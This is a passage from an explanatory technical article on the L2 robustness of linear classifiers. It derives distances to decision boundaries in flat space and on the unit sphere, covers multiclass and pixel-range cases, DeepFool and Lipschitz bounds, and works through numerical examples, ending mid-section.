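# The L2 robustness of linear classifiers: distance to the decision boundary, in flat space and on the unit sphere

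## Linear classifiers, L2 perturbations and the unit sphere

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by adding up their features with fixed weights and checking whether the total is positive or negative. The inputs are lists of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the two classes might be the handwritten digits 4 and 5. The classifier's L2 robustness is the straight-line distance an input has to move before its class changes. Because the boundary between the classes is flat, a short formula gives this distance exactly. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so researchers have to search for the distance. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports distances sampled over many directions and test images.

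### Score, boundary and distance

Write an input as a vector x with d coordinates. The classifier has a weight vector w, also with d coordinates, and a single number b, the intercept. From these it computes the score

f(x) = w·x + b,

where w·x multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the products. A positive score means class +1 and a negative score class −1. With w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the input (2, 1) has the score 6 + 4 − 5 = 5 and falls in class +1, while the input (0, 0) has the score −5 and falls in class −1.

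The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary. It is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and in general a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane, and b shifts the hyperplane away from the origin. If b = 0, the boundary passes through the origin and the classifier is called homogeneous.

A perturbation is a vector r added to the input, and its L2 norm ||r|| is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. In high dimensions, small changes add up. If each of the 784 pixels in a 28-by-28 image changes by 0.01, the perturbation has length 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. Measured by its largest coordinate alone, the same perturbation has size 0.01. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires a claim of robustness to specify the norm and the permitted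 radius. The symbol ε denotes the permitted L2 length, or budget.

Many authors call any small, deliberately chosen change an adversarial perturbation. The narrower sense is the useful one for linear classifiers: the smallest change that alters the output. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, define it as the shortest r for which f(x) and f(x + r) no longer share a sign, and they count landing exactly on the boundary as a change. For a linear classifier its length is the distance to the boundary,

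|f(x)| / ||w||,

a formula that *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) states as a lemma, together with the perturbation that achieves it. In the example ||w|| = 5, so the input (2, 1) lies at distance 5/5 = 1. The perturbation (−0.6, −0.8), which has length 1, carries it to (1.4, 0.2), where the score is 4.2 + 0.8 − 5 = 0. Doubling both w and b would double the score to 10 and leave the boundary, and the distance, where they were. A large score is therefore no evidence of robustness until someone divides it by ||w||.

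Machine learning researchers studied distances to a hyperplane long before they studied adversarial perturbations. The perceptron, which Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, learns a linear classifier by correcting w after each mistake, and in 1962 Novikoff proved a limit on the number of mistakes. Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, give that limit as r²/ρ², where r bounds the length of the training inputs and some separating hyperplane is at least ρ away from all of them. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, looked for the hyperplane with the widest gap between the classes, because it should make few errors on new data. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) raised the question of small chosen changes in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. On a network with two hidden layers that read handwritten digits, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of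 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, while chosen changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made it fail on every image. One of their linear classifiers had an error of 5% under the same noise and 100% under chosen changes averaging 0.062. Linear classifiers thus have the same problem, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out, although many readers took it for a flaw of deep networks in particular. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard then analysed the linear case mathematically, asking how robust any linear classifier could be and how much random noise differs from a chosen perturbation.

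### From one input to a dataset

"Worst case" has two meanings in this literature. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) applies it to the perturbation, so the worst case for a given input is the direction that reaches the boundary in the shortest distance. For a linear classifier, this direction is along w or its opposite, depending only on which side of the boundary the input lies. The other meaning applies to the input, so the worst case is the point in a dataset closest to the boundary. A dataset can have one point very close to the boundary and a thousand far from it, and each of those thousand points still has a worst-case direction in the first sense.

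Let y be the true label of x, either +1 or −1. The signed distance is y f(x) / ||w||, which equals the distance to the boundary when the classifier is right about x and is negative when it is wrong. The margin is the smallest signed distance over a dataset, so it reflects the worst direction at the worst input. Average robustness is the mean unsigned distance over the data distribution, still in the worst direction for each input. Robust error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, either as given or after some perturbation of L2 length at most ε. For a linear classifier, this is the share of inputs with a signed distance of ε or less.

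These measures can give different results even for four points on a line. Suppose an input with label −1 is at 0, and inputs with label +1 are at 2, 5 and 7. With w = 1, a classifier is a threshold that assigns +1 to everything above it, and an input's distance to the boundary is its distance to the threshold. The figures below are calculated from this example.

| Classifier | Signed distances of 0, 2, 5, 7 | Margin | Average robustness | Robust error at ε = 0.75 | Robust error at ε = 1.25 |
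|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, threshold 1 | 1, 1, 4, 6 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 50% |
| B, threshold 0.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 4.5, 6.5 | 0.5 | 3.25 | 25% | 25% |
| C, threshold −3 | −3, 5, 8, 10 | −3 | 6.5 | 25% | 25% |

A has the larger margin because its threshold sits in the middle of the gap. B has the higher average robustness because moving the threshold to the left reduces one point's robustness by half a unit and increases that of each of the other three by half a unit. A has the lower robust error at the smaller budget and B at the larger one, so changing ε can reverse the ranking even under a single measure.

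Classifier C puts all four points in class +1 and gets one of them wrong, yet it has the highest average robustness by a wide margin. This is possible because average robustness ignores the true labels, as Fawzi and colleagues say of their own definition in 2015. They note that a classifier with a constant output is perfectly robust but not much use. They also point out that Szegedy and colleagues averaged the change needed to *misclassify* an input, which is zero for an input that is already misclassified. By that measure C would drop from 6.5 to 5.75 (arithmetic) and still come first, so either average should be reported with an error rate.

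Authors use the word "margin" for at least three quantities. Cortes and Vapnik measure the full gap between the two classes along w, which is twice the distance from a central boundary to the nearest point. Lecture notes from the University of Washington mention the same usage and give the width of the strip between the classes as 2/||w|| when w is scaled so that the nearest points have scores of +1 and −1. For classifier A that width is 2, and the smallest signed distance is 1. Project Rhea's *A proof of the convergence of the Perceptron* distinguishes a "functional margin", the label times the raw score, from a "geometrical margin", which is a distance. For the input (2, 1) above, with label +1, the functional margin is 5 and the geometrical margin is 1.

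### The unit sphere

The unit sphere is the set of all inputs of length one. It is a circle when d = 2 and the surface of a ball when d = 3. Data usually lie on it because someone has divided each vector by its length, which turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.6, 0.8). For images, this removes differences in overall brightness, since multiplying every pixel by the same positive number changes the vector's length but not its direction. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard scaled their images of handwritten digits this way. Embeddings, the vectors that a neural network computes to represent a text or an image, are often scaled this way too, because the dot product of two vectors of length one is the cosine of the angle between them, a common measure of similarity.

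The uniform distribution on the sphere gives each region a probability proportional to its area, so no direction is more likely than another. One can sample a point from it by drawing d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution and dividing the vector they form by its length. Real images and embeddings are not distributed this way, but the uniform distribution is still useful as a model that is simple enough to calculate with and as a definition of a random direction.

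Another measure of robustness is the noise radius of an input, the largest length at which a perturbation in a uniformly random direction changes the output with at most a stated probability. Fawzi and colleagues used a probability of 1% in their 2015 experiments. On the line in the example above, half of all random perturbations point straight at the boundary, so the noise radius at 1% equals the distance to the boundary. In higher dimensions, many more directions run almost parallel to the boundary, and the noise radius is larger than the distance.

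A hyperplane that crosses the sphere divides it into two spherical caps, which are equal if the classifier is homogeneous. For w = (3, 4) on the unit circle, an intercept of −2.5 puts the boundary at distance 2.5/5 = 0.5 from the origin. The cap on the positive side is then an arc of 120 degrees, which has probability one third under the uniform distribution. An intercept of −6 puts the boundary at distance 1.2, outside the circle, so every input on the circle gets the same class.

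There are also two ways to measure the distance between two points on the sphere. One is the length of the straight line between them, which passes through the inside of the ball. The other is the angular distance, the length of the shortest path along the surface, which on the unit sphere equals the angle between the points in radians. Two perpendicular unit vectors are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart in a straight line and π/2 ≈ 1.57 apart along the sphere. The difference matters when the perturbed input must also have length one. Fawzi and colleagues do not require this, and they allow the perturbed point to leave the region where the data lie.

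### The radius of the data

A distance of 0.1 could be large or negligible, depending on the length of the inputs. If every input and the intercept are multiplied by R while w stays fixed, every score and every distance to the boundary is also multiplied by R, but each input keeps its class. Distances for the same data are therefore √d times as large on a sphere of radius √d as on the unit sphere, which is a factor of 28 at d = 784.

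Radius 1 and radius √d are both common in theoretical work. Radius 1 suits normalized data. Radius √d makes the average squared coordinate equal to 1, and it is close to the typical length of a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, quote a standard result that, in any dimension, the probability that such a vector's length differs from its mean by more than t is at most 2e^(−t²/2). For t = 3 this bound is about 2.2%, so at d = 784 nearly all the vectors have lengths within 3 of the mean, which is close to 28.

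Daniely and Mehalel avoid the ambiguity by stating distances relative to the input. They note that if w has a random direction, changing the sign of w·x requires, with high probability, a perturbation of at least the order of ||x||/√d. Ignoring constants, at d = 784 this works out to about 0.036 on the unit sphere and 1 on the sphere of radius 28. The second number seems much more reassuring, but both are the same fraction of the input's length. Rescaling the data also leaves Novikoff's limit on the perceptron's mistakes unchanged, because the limit depends only on the ratio of r to ρ. The perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes on inputs of length 1 with a margin of 0.1, and the same limit holds for inputs of length 28 with a margin of 2.8.

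Published figures need the same check. For a linear support vector machine separating the digits 4 and 5, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard measured an average robustness of 0.08 on images of length one. The average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72. On a sphere of radius 28 these would become 2.24 and 20.2, and their ratio would stay at about one ninth (arithmetic). Szegedy and colleagues report 0.062 for one of their linear classifiers, but this figure is not directly comparable with 0.08. It is a root-mean-square change per pixel, the L2 length divided by √784, on images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. The L2 length is about 1.74 (arithmetic), and comparing it with 0.08 would require knowing the length of the original images.

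## Computing the smallest perturbation that changes one output

### Two classes

Adding a perturbation r to an input x changes the score by w·r, because f(x + r) = w·(x + r) + b = f(x) + w·r. To bring x to the decision boundary, the perturbation has to cancel the score:

w·r = −f(x).

Many perturbations can change the output. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 2), the score is 9 + 8 − 5 = 12, so any r with 3r₁ + 4r₂ = −12 moves x to the decision boundary. Changing only the first coordinate takes a perturbation of length 4, and changing only the second takes one of length 3. A perturbation that changes both can be shorter.

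The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality sets the limit. For any two vectors, |w·r| ≤ ||w|| ||r||, with equality only when one is a multiple of the other. Putting −f(x) in place of w·r gives |f(x)| ≤ ||w|| ||r||, and therefore

||r|| ≥ |f(x)| / ||w||.

No shorter perturbation reaches the boundary, and none can jump over it, since the score has to pass through zero before it changes sign. To find a perturbation of exactly this length, set r = cw. Then w·r = c||w||², which equals −f(x) when c = −f(x)/||w||², so the minimising perturbation is

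r = −f(x) w / ||w||².

In the example, r = −12 × (3, 4)/25 = (−1.44, −1.92), which has length 12/5 = 2.4. It moves x to (1.56, 0.08), where the score is 4.68 + 0.32 − 5 = 0. A perturbation at an angle θ to this one must be 1/cos θ times as long to reach the boundary. If only the second coordinate changes, cos θ = 0.8 and the length is 2.4/0.8 = 3, as before.

The new point lies exactly on the boundary, where a program may still assign the old class. To avoid this, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02. In this example, that would change the score from 0 to −0.24.

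The same argument works for other measures of perturbation size. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) proves the general version with Hölder's inequality. The norm of w in the denominator depends on how the perturbation is measured. If its size is its largest absolute coordinate, the denominator is the sum of the absolute weights, and the smallest perturbation in the example has size 12/7 ≈ 1.71 instead of 2.4.

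### Several classes

A linear classifier with more than two classes has a weight vector w_j and an intercept b_j for each class j. It computes a score f_j(x) = w_j·x + b_j for every class and outputs the class with the highest one. If that class is k, the smallest perturbation that changes the output has length

min over j ≠ k of (f_k(x) − f_j(x)) / ||w_k − w_j||.

To prove this, take one rival class j at a time. The gap f_k − f_j is itself a linear score, with weights w_k − w_j and intercept b_k − b_j, so by the two-class result it takes a perturbation of length at least (f_k(x) − f_j(x)) / ||w_k − w_j|| to close it. The output can change only if at least one gap closes. Any perturbation that changes it must therefore be at least as long as the smallest of these lengths. That length is also enough, because the two-class perturbation for the nearest rival brings its score level with that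 of class k. (If w_j = w_k, the gap is the same everywhere and class j can be left out.)

The class whose decision boundary is nearest need not be the one with the second-highest score. Suppose classes 1, 2 and 3 have weights (2, 0), (1.5, 0) and (−2, 0) and intercepts 5, 4 and 3. At x = (0, 0) the scores equal the intercepts, so class 1 scores highest and class 2 second-highest. The boundary between classes 1 and 2 is at distance (5 − 4)/0.5 = 2 from x, while the boundary between classes 1 and 3 is at distance (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5.

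| Rival | Gap in score | Length of weight difference | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Class 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

Class 3 is four times closer than class 2. As x₁ decreases, the score of class 3 rises while the scores of classes 1 and 2 fall at similar rates. The perturbation (−0.5, 0) brings the three scores to 4, 3.25 and 4. At (−2, 0), classes 1 and 2 tie at 1, but class 3 scores 7. The classifier never outputs class 2, because class 2 scores higher than class 1 only where x₁ < −2 and higher than class 3 only where x₁ > −2/7. The distance for a single rival is therefore the size of the smallest perturbation that makes its score equal to that of the current class. Making the classifier output the rival may require a larger perturbation or be impossible.

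Researchers often use the gap between the two highest scores as a quick measure of robustness. According to *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024), this gap is proportional to the distance from the decision boundary when the weight vectors are all equally far from one another. In the example, the distances between the weight vectors are 0.5, 3.5 and 4, and the class with the second-highest score is not the one with the nearest boundary.

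### Inputs with a valid range

When pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, the minimising perturbation may push some of them outside this range, and the result is then not a valid image. Restricting inputs to this range only rules out perturbations, so |f(x)| / ||w|| remains a lower bound on the distance, but the true distance may be larger.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, show how to find it exactly. For an input with a positive score, choose a number λ ≥ 0, start from the vector −λw, and clip each coordinate so that the pixel stays in range:

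r_i = −λw_i, but no lower than −x_i and no higher than 1 − x_i.

As λ grows, w·r falls steadily. The right λ is the one at which w·r = −f(x). If the score is negative, the same method works after reversing the signs of w and b.

For w = (3, 4), b = −1.2 and the two-pixel image x = (0.9, 0.1), the score is 2.7 + 0.4 − 1.2 = 1.9, so the formula gives a distance of 0.38. The corresponding perturbation, (−0.228, −0.304), would lower the second pixel to −0.204. With clipping, the second pixel reaches zero at λ = 0.1/4 = 0.025, when the score has dropped by 0.025 × 25 = 0.625 to 1.275. After that, only the first pixel can change, and the score falls by 3² = 9 per unit of λ. The score reaches zero after a further 1.275/9 ≈ 0.142, at λ ≈ 0.167. The resulting perturbation is (−0.5, −0.1), with a length of 0.51, about a third more than the formula gives.

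No shorter valid perturbation reaches the boundary. At the λ just found, the quantity ½||r||² + λ(w·r + f(x)) splits into a separate parabola for each coordinate, lowest at r_i = −λw_i, so the clipped value minimizes each parabola within the permitted range. Any other valid perturbation r′ that reaches or crosses the boundary therefore gives this quantity a value at least as large as r does. The second term is zero for r and zero or negative for r′, so ||r′|| is at least ||r||.

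Computing the unrestricted perturbation and then clipping it can fail to reach the boundary. In the example, this gives (−0.228, −0.1) and leaves the score at about 0.82, well short of the boundary. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out that DeepFool handles the range this way, whereas their own attack uses the exact calculation. The exact calculation is also fast, because each pixel reaches its limit at a known value of λ. A program can sort these values and find the interval that contains the answer in time proportional to d log d.

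Sometimes no valid perturbation changes the output, because every valid image lies on the same side of the boundary. Setting each pixel to 0 where its weight is positive and to 1 where its weight is negative gives the lowest possible score. If that score is positive, every valid image has a positive score. With w = (3, 4) and b = 0.5, the lowest score is 0.5, so no valid perturbation changes the output, although the formula still returns a finite distance.

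With several classes, one needs the exact calculation for only a few rival classes. Croce and colleagues sort the rivals by their unrestricted distances and check them in that order, stopping once the smallest exact distance found is below the next unrestricted one. When they applied this to guarantees for neural networks, respecting the pixel range raised the guaranteed distances by 20% on average. Clipping does not apply when inputs must keep length one, because the sphere is curved.

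### Common errors

The simplest test of a reported distance is to add the perturbation to the original input, compute the score again, and measure how far the input has moved. The new score should be zero, and the input should have moved by the reported distance. Each error below makes a result fail at least one of these checks.

The input (3, 2) is 2.4 from the boundary, so reporting its score of 12 as the distance would overstate it. A step of length 12 in the worst direction takes the score to 12 − 60 = −48, far past the boundary. Rescaling the weights and intercept together changes the score but not the boundary.

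The intercept can end up in ||w|| through a common programming shortcut, in which the programmer appends a constant 1 to every input and treats b as the last weight. The weight vector (3, 4) then becomes (3, 4, −5), with length √50 ≈ 7.07, and the computed distance is 12/7.07 ≈ 1.70 instead of 2.4. The corresponding perturbation, (−0.72, −0.96, 1.2), changes the constant from 1 to 2.2. But the constant is fixed, and the changes to the first two coordinates alone lower the score only from 12 to 6. The computed distance is always too small unless the intercept is zero. It also depends on where the origin is. For example, moving every input by (1, 1) and adjusting the intercept to −12 leaves the true distance at 2.4 but lowers the computed one to 12/13 ≈ 0.92. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, also leave out intercepts when they bound how fast a network's output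 can change, because an intercept shifts the output without making it more sensitive to the input.

Standardised features cause a less obvious error. Standardising replaces each feature x_i with (x_i − m_i)/s_i, where m_i is its mean and s_i its standard deviation over the training data. A weight w_i on the standardised feature acts as a weight of w_i/s_i on the original one, so the distance in original units is

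|f(x)| / √(Σ (w_i/s_i)²).

If the weights on the standardised features are w = (3, 4), the standard deviations are 0.25 and 0.8, and the score is 12, then dividing each weight by its standard deviation gives effective weights of (12, 5) in original units. The distance to the boundary is 12/13 ≈ 0.92 in original units and 2.4 in standardised ones. The worst direction also changes, since the second feature moves more in standardised units and the first moves more in original units. Converting the standardised perturbation (−1.44, −1.92) to original units gives (−0.36, −1.54), which reaches the boundary, so the mistake can't be detected by recomputing the score. It can be detected only from the perturbation's length of 1.58, which is neither the reported 2.4 nor the minimum of 0.92. A distance in standardised units is appropriate if the budget is stated in standard deviations.

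Standardisation is a simple case of computing linear features before the classifier. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) treats the general case, in which a matrix W turns the input x into features Wx and a linear classifier with weights u classifies them. The effective weight vector on the input is then Wᵀu, and the distance to the boundary is |f(x)| / ||Wᵀu||. In ordinary principal component analysis, a method of reducing data to a few coordinates, the rows of W are perpendicular and have length one, so ||Wᵀu|| equals ||u|| and dividing by ||u|| gives the correct distance. If the rows are instead (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), they still have length one but are not perpendicular. With u = (3, 4), the effective weights are (5.4, 3.2), so an input with a score of 12 is 1.91 from the boundary, whereas dividing by ||u||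 would give 2.4.

If a neural network computes the features, no fixed matrix does the conversion. The last layer of most classification networks is linear, so |f(x)| / ||w|| is easy to calculate there, but it measures how far the feature vector has to move, and perturbations are normally applied to the image. Fawzi and colleagues draw the same distinction for kernel support vector machines, whose margin is a distance in feature space. Treating this value as the distance the image has to move is an error, most obviously because the perturbation has one coordinate per feature, perhaps 512, when the image has 784 pixels. There may also be no image that produces the perturbed features.

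### Nonlinear classifiers

The formula is also useful for nonlinear classifiers, because a smooth function is almost linear close to any point. DeepFool linearises f at the current point x, with the gradient ∇f(x) in place of w, and takes the step −f(x)∇f(x)/||∇f(x)||² that would reach the boundary if the linear approximation were exact. It repeats this from each new point until the class changes. With several classes, each step moves toward the nearest class boundary according to the multiclass formula.

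Once the class has changed, the length of DeepFool's total perturbation is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, because the smallest perturbation that changes the class can be no longer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee the optimum. For example, let f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4, whose boundary is an ellipse, and start at (1, 0). The score is −3 and the gradient is (2, 0), so the first step is (1.5, 0). It lands at (2.5, 0), where the score is 2.25, and the method stops with a perturbation of length 1.5. Going back along the same line to the boundary would reduce this to 1. The shortest distance to the boundary is about 0.82, reached at about (1.33, 0.75). Getting there requires changing x₂, but the gradient at (1, 0) has no x₂ component.

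Croce and Hein designed their attack to reduce this excess, though its result is still an upper bound. At each step, the attack projects both the current point and the original input onto the linearised boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections, which keeps the search near the original. Whenever the class changes, it moves a tenth of the way back toward the original input and continues from there.

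A single linearisation guarantees less than the full procedure. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* defines a network's local robustness at an input as the distance from that input to the decision boundary of the linear model that matches the network there. This distance can be too high or too low if the network stops being linear before the boundary. Croce and colleagues show when it is exact for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network is linear within each of many flat-sided regions. If the linear model's boundary is at least as close to the input as the edge of the input's region, the linear model gives the true distance. Otherwise, the distance to the edge is a lower bound on the true distance.

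In normally trained networks the regions are tiny, and the exact case applied to at most 1.12% of test images. Training a network with one hidden layer to have larger regions gave exact distances for 12,596 of 12,630 test images in a dataset of German traffic signs. Compared with these distances, the perturbations found by a widely used attack by Carlini and Wagner were at least 10% too long for 18.5% of the test images, and the worst was 235% too long. An attack that does well on average can therefore badly overstate the robustness of a particular input.

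A lower bound on the size of the perturbation requires a limit on how fast the score can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance t never changes the output by more than Lt. If the score gap between class k and a rival class j has Lipschitz constant L, closing the gap takes a perturbation of length at least (f_k(x) − f_j(x))/L. No perturbation shorter than the smallest such value over all rivals can change the predicted class.

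L only has to hold near the input. Hein and Andriushchenko set L to the largest gradient length within a radius R of the input. No perturbation shorter than both R and the gap divided by L can then change the class, and they choose R to make this guaranteed distance as large as possible. For the ellipse, the gradient grows without limit far from the origin, so no constant works for the whole plane. Within 0.586 of (1, 0), however, its length never exceeds 5.12. The gap at (1, 0) is 3, and 3/5.12 is also 0.586, so no perturbation shorter than 0.586 changes the class. The true distance is 0.82, which lies between this guarantee and DeepFool's 1.5.

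For real networks the bracket can be much wider. The usual way to bound L is to multiply bounds for the separate layers, which assumes that every layer stretches the perturbation as much as it can. In a network trained without special regularisation, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that the constant calculated this way was about 40 times the largest gradient they could find. With other, smaller losses included, the total difference between the guaranteed distance and DeepFool's perturbation works out to a factor of about 82. Hein and Andriushchenko used local constants, which made their guarantees for networks with one hidden layer up to eight times better than global ones did. But a local constant has to be a proven maximum. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, call numerical global bounds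 vacuous for standard pretrained networks and estimate local values from perturbed inputs instead. They warn that an estimate can come out too low and invalidate the guarantee without any sign that it has. On one standard image classifier, their detectors rejected every adversarial image tested within the budget, but the guarantee covered only 62–82% of them.

A Lipschitz bound can underestimate the distance to the decision boundary even when every layer is linear. One bound from Tsuzuku and colleagues treats all the class scores as one vector and divides the gap by √2 times that vector's Lipschitz constant. In the three-class example above, the constant is √(2² + 1.5² + 2²) ≈ 3.20, and the guaranteed distance is 1/(1.41 × 3.20) ≈ 0.22, less than half the true 0.5. Their other bound treats each pair of classes separately and gives exactly 0.5.

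For a linear classifier, the pairwise lower bound and the upper bound from DeepFool both equal the exact distance to the decision boundary. The gradient of the gap between any two class scores is the same everywhere, so its length is the gap's exact Lipschitz constant, and DeepFool's first linearisation is the classifier itself. For the two-class input (3, 2), the lower bound and the length of DeepFool's step to the boundary are both 12/5 = 2.4.

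## Measuring distance when inputs must stay on the unit sphere

The smallest perturbation in flat space usually changes an input's length. With w = (0, 1) and b = 0, the unit vector (0.8, 0.6) is 0.6 from the boundary, and the smallest perturbation moves it to (0.8, 0), which has length 0.8. If the perturbed input must also have length one, it has to move further to reach the boundary.

### Where the boundary meets the sphere

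Dividing w and b by ||w|| changes no prediction, so let ||w|| = 1 and write the boundary as w·x = t, with t = −b. Any point on it has the form y = tw + v, where v is perpendicular to w. Then ||y||² = t² + ||v||², and y has length one exactly when ||v|| = √(1 − t²). The boundary therefore meets the sphere in a circle with centre tw and radius √(1 − t²). (When d is above 3, this "circle" is itself a sphere, with one dimension fewer than the original.)

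If t = 0, the radius is 1 and the boundary is a great circle, like the equator on a globe. If 0 < |t| < 1, the boundary is a smaller circle, like a parallel of latitude. If |t| = 1, the hyperplane touches the sphere at one point. If |t| > 1, it misses the sphere, so every input on the sphere gets the same class.

The flat distance alone does not show when this last case occurs. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4) and b = −6, where t = 1.2, the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) has a flat distance of only 0.2, but the perturbation moves it to (0.72, 0.96), which has length 1.2.

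Since w·y is the cosine of the angle between w and y, the boundary circle consists of all points at angle arccos t from w. *Principal nested shape space analysis of molecular dynamics data* (Dryden, Kim and colleagues, 2019) defines its circles this way and gives the radius as the sine of the angle, which equals √(1 − t²).

The threshold t is easy to confuse with the corresponding angle, arccos t. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives an example where one class occupies a cap of angular radius θ₀ around a point P, and the proof states the classifier's rule as x·P ≥ θ₀. The threshold should apparently be cos θ₀. For a half-sphere, θ₀ is π/2 ≈ 1.57, but the inner product of two unit vectors is at most 1.

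### The shortest path along the sphere

Let s = w·x, and split both the input x and a boundary point y into parts along w and perpendicular to it:

x = sw + √(1 − s²) u and y = tw + √(1 − t²) v,

where u and v are now unit vectors perpendicular to w. Their inner product is

x·y = st + √(1 − s²) √(1 − t²) (u·v).

Only u·v depends on which boundary point we choose, and it is at most 1. The largest possible value of x·y is therefore st + √(1 − s²) √(1 − t²), which is the cosine of arccos s − arccos t. A larger inner product means a smaller angle, so the angular distance from x to the boundary is

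δ = |arccos(w·x) − arccos(t)|.

The boundary is the set of points on the sphere whose dot product with w is t. The nearest boundary point to x lies on the great circle through x and w. The shortest path follows that circle, toward w if w·x is below t and away from w if it is above. For example, if w = (0, 1), x = (0.8, 0.6) and t = 0.3, then x is 0.927 radians from w and the boundary is 1.266 radians from w, so the distance from x to the boundary is 0.339. The path ends at (0.954, 0.3).

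Statisticians use the same expression to fit circles to data on a sphere. Monem, Dryden and George (2025), in *Principal nested spheres for high-dimensional data*, choose an axis v and an angle r to minimise the sum of the squared residuals arccos(v·x) − r. The residual is negative inside the cap around v, where a classifier with w = v outputs +1. The signed angular distance y(arccos t − arccos(w·x)), where y is now the label, is positive for correctly classified inputs.

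For t = 0 the formula reduces to arcsin|w·x|. *Linear Classifiers in Product Space Forms* (Tabaghi, Pan et al., 2021) proves this result for spheres of any radius. The proof finds the nearest boundary point by projecting x onto the hyperplane and rescaling the result to the sphere. This method works only for a homogeneous classifier. In the example with t = 0.3, the projection is (0.8, 0.3), and rescaling it gives (0.936, 0.351), which is still in class +1.

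If x equals w or −w, it has no component perpendicular to w, so u is undefined. The distance formula still holds, but every boundary point is equally near. *Principal Component Analysis in Space Forms* notes that inputs 90° from a great circle also have no unique nearest point on it.

### Four distances for one input

The angular distance δ is one of four reasonable measurements. Another is the straight-line distance between x and the nearest boundary point on the sphere. Since ||x − y||² = 2 − 2x·y for points on the unit sphere, the same boundary point minimises both distances, and the straight-line distance is 2 sin(δ/2). A third is the flat distance from x to the hyperplane, |w·x − t|.

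The remaining measurement applies when a system accepts vectors of any length and rescales them to length one before classifying. A raw input z then lies on the boundary when w·z = t||z||. This boundary is a cone of rays from the origin at the angle arccos t from w. The ray nearest x makes an angle δ with x, so the distance from x to the cone is sin δ if δ is at most a right angle. For larger δ, the nearest point of the cone is its tip, at distance 1. The tip is the zero vector, which the system cannot rescale, but a perturbation slightly longer than 1 can produce an input pointing in any direction.

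These are the values for three cases (arithmetic):

| Measurement | Formula | w·x = 0.6, t = 0 | w·x = 0.6, t = 0.3 | w·x = −0.6, t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat distance to the hyperplane | \|w·x − t\| | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.900 |
| Distance to the cone | sin δ | 0.600 | 0.332 | 0.812 |
| Straight-line distance on the sphere | 2 sin(δ/2) | 0.632 | 0.337 | 0.913 |
| Angular distance | δ | 0.644 | 0.339 | 0.948 |

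At t = 0 the cone is the hyperplane, so the first two rows agree. Similarly, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) note in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* that if the last layer of a neural network has no intercept, changing the length of the feature vector cannot change the label.

In the last column, the distance to the cone is smaller than the flat distance, which happens whenever w·x and t have opposite signs. The perturbation shortens (0.8, −0.6) to (0.556, 0.175), a vector of length 0.583, and rescaling then stretches it to (0.954, 0.3). The flat distance of 0.9 therefore overstates this system's robustness. For the other two measurements, the flat distance is always a lower bound, as it is for pixels with a valid range.

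### Choosing a measurement

The right measurement depends on what an attacker can do:

- If the attacker can add any vector to the input and the classifier uses the result as it stands, the flat distance applies. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard measured this on their normalised digits.
- If the system rescales after the attack, use the distance to the cone, multiplied by the original length of the input. A raw input of length 10 with δ = 0.339 can withstand any perturbation shorter than 3.32.
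- If the attacker has to submit another unit vector and the budget is an L2 length, use the straight-line distance.
- If the limit is on the cosine similarity between the original and the perturbed vector, use the angular distance. An attacker who must keep the similarity at 0.95 or more can turn the vector by at most arccos 0.95 ≈ 0.318, too little to change an output at δ = 0.339.

For small δ, the last three distances are nearly equal. The angular distance exceeds the distance to the cone by a fraction of about δ²/6, which is 0.1% at δ = 0.08. But close to the boundary, the flat distance is about √(1 − t²) times the angular distance, no matter how small both are. At t = 0.9 that factor is 0.44, so an input with w·x = 0.91 is 0.01 from the hyperplane but 0.0235 from the boundary along the sphere.

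Results stated in one distance often carry over to another. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) use angular distance and point out that it is never smaller than the straight-line distance, which is never smaller than the largest change in any coordinate. If some point within an angular distance of ε changes the output, it is also within ε by the other two measures. Robustness guarantees carry over in the opposite direction. If no point on the sphere within a straight-line distance of ε changes the output, none within an angular distance of ε does either.

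### Several classes with unit-length class vectors

Suppose each class j has a weight vector w_j of length one and no intercept, and the classifier outputs the class with the largest w_j·x. For a unit-length input,

||x − w_j||² = ||x||² + ||w_j||² − 2w_j·x = 2 − 2w_j·x,

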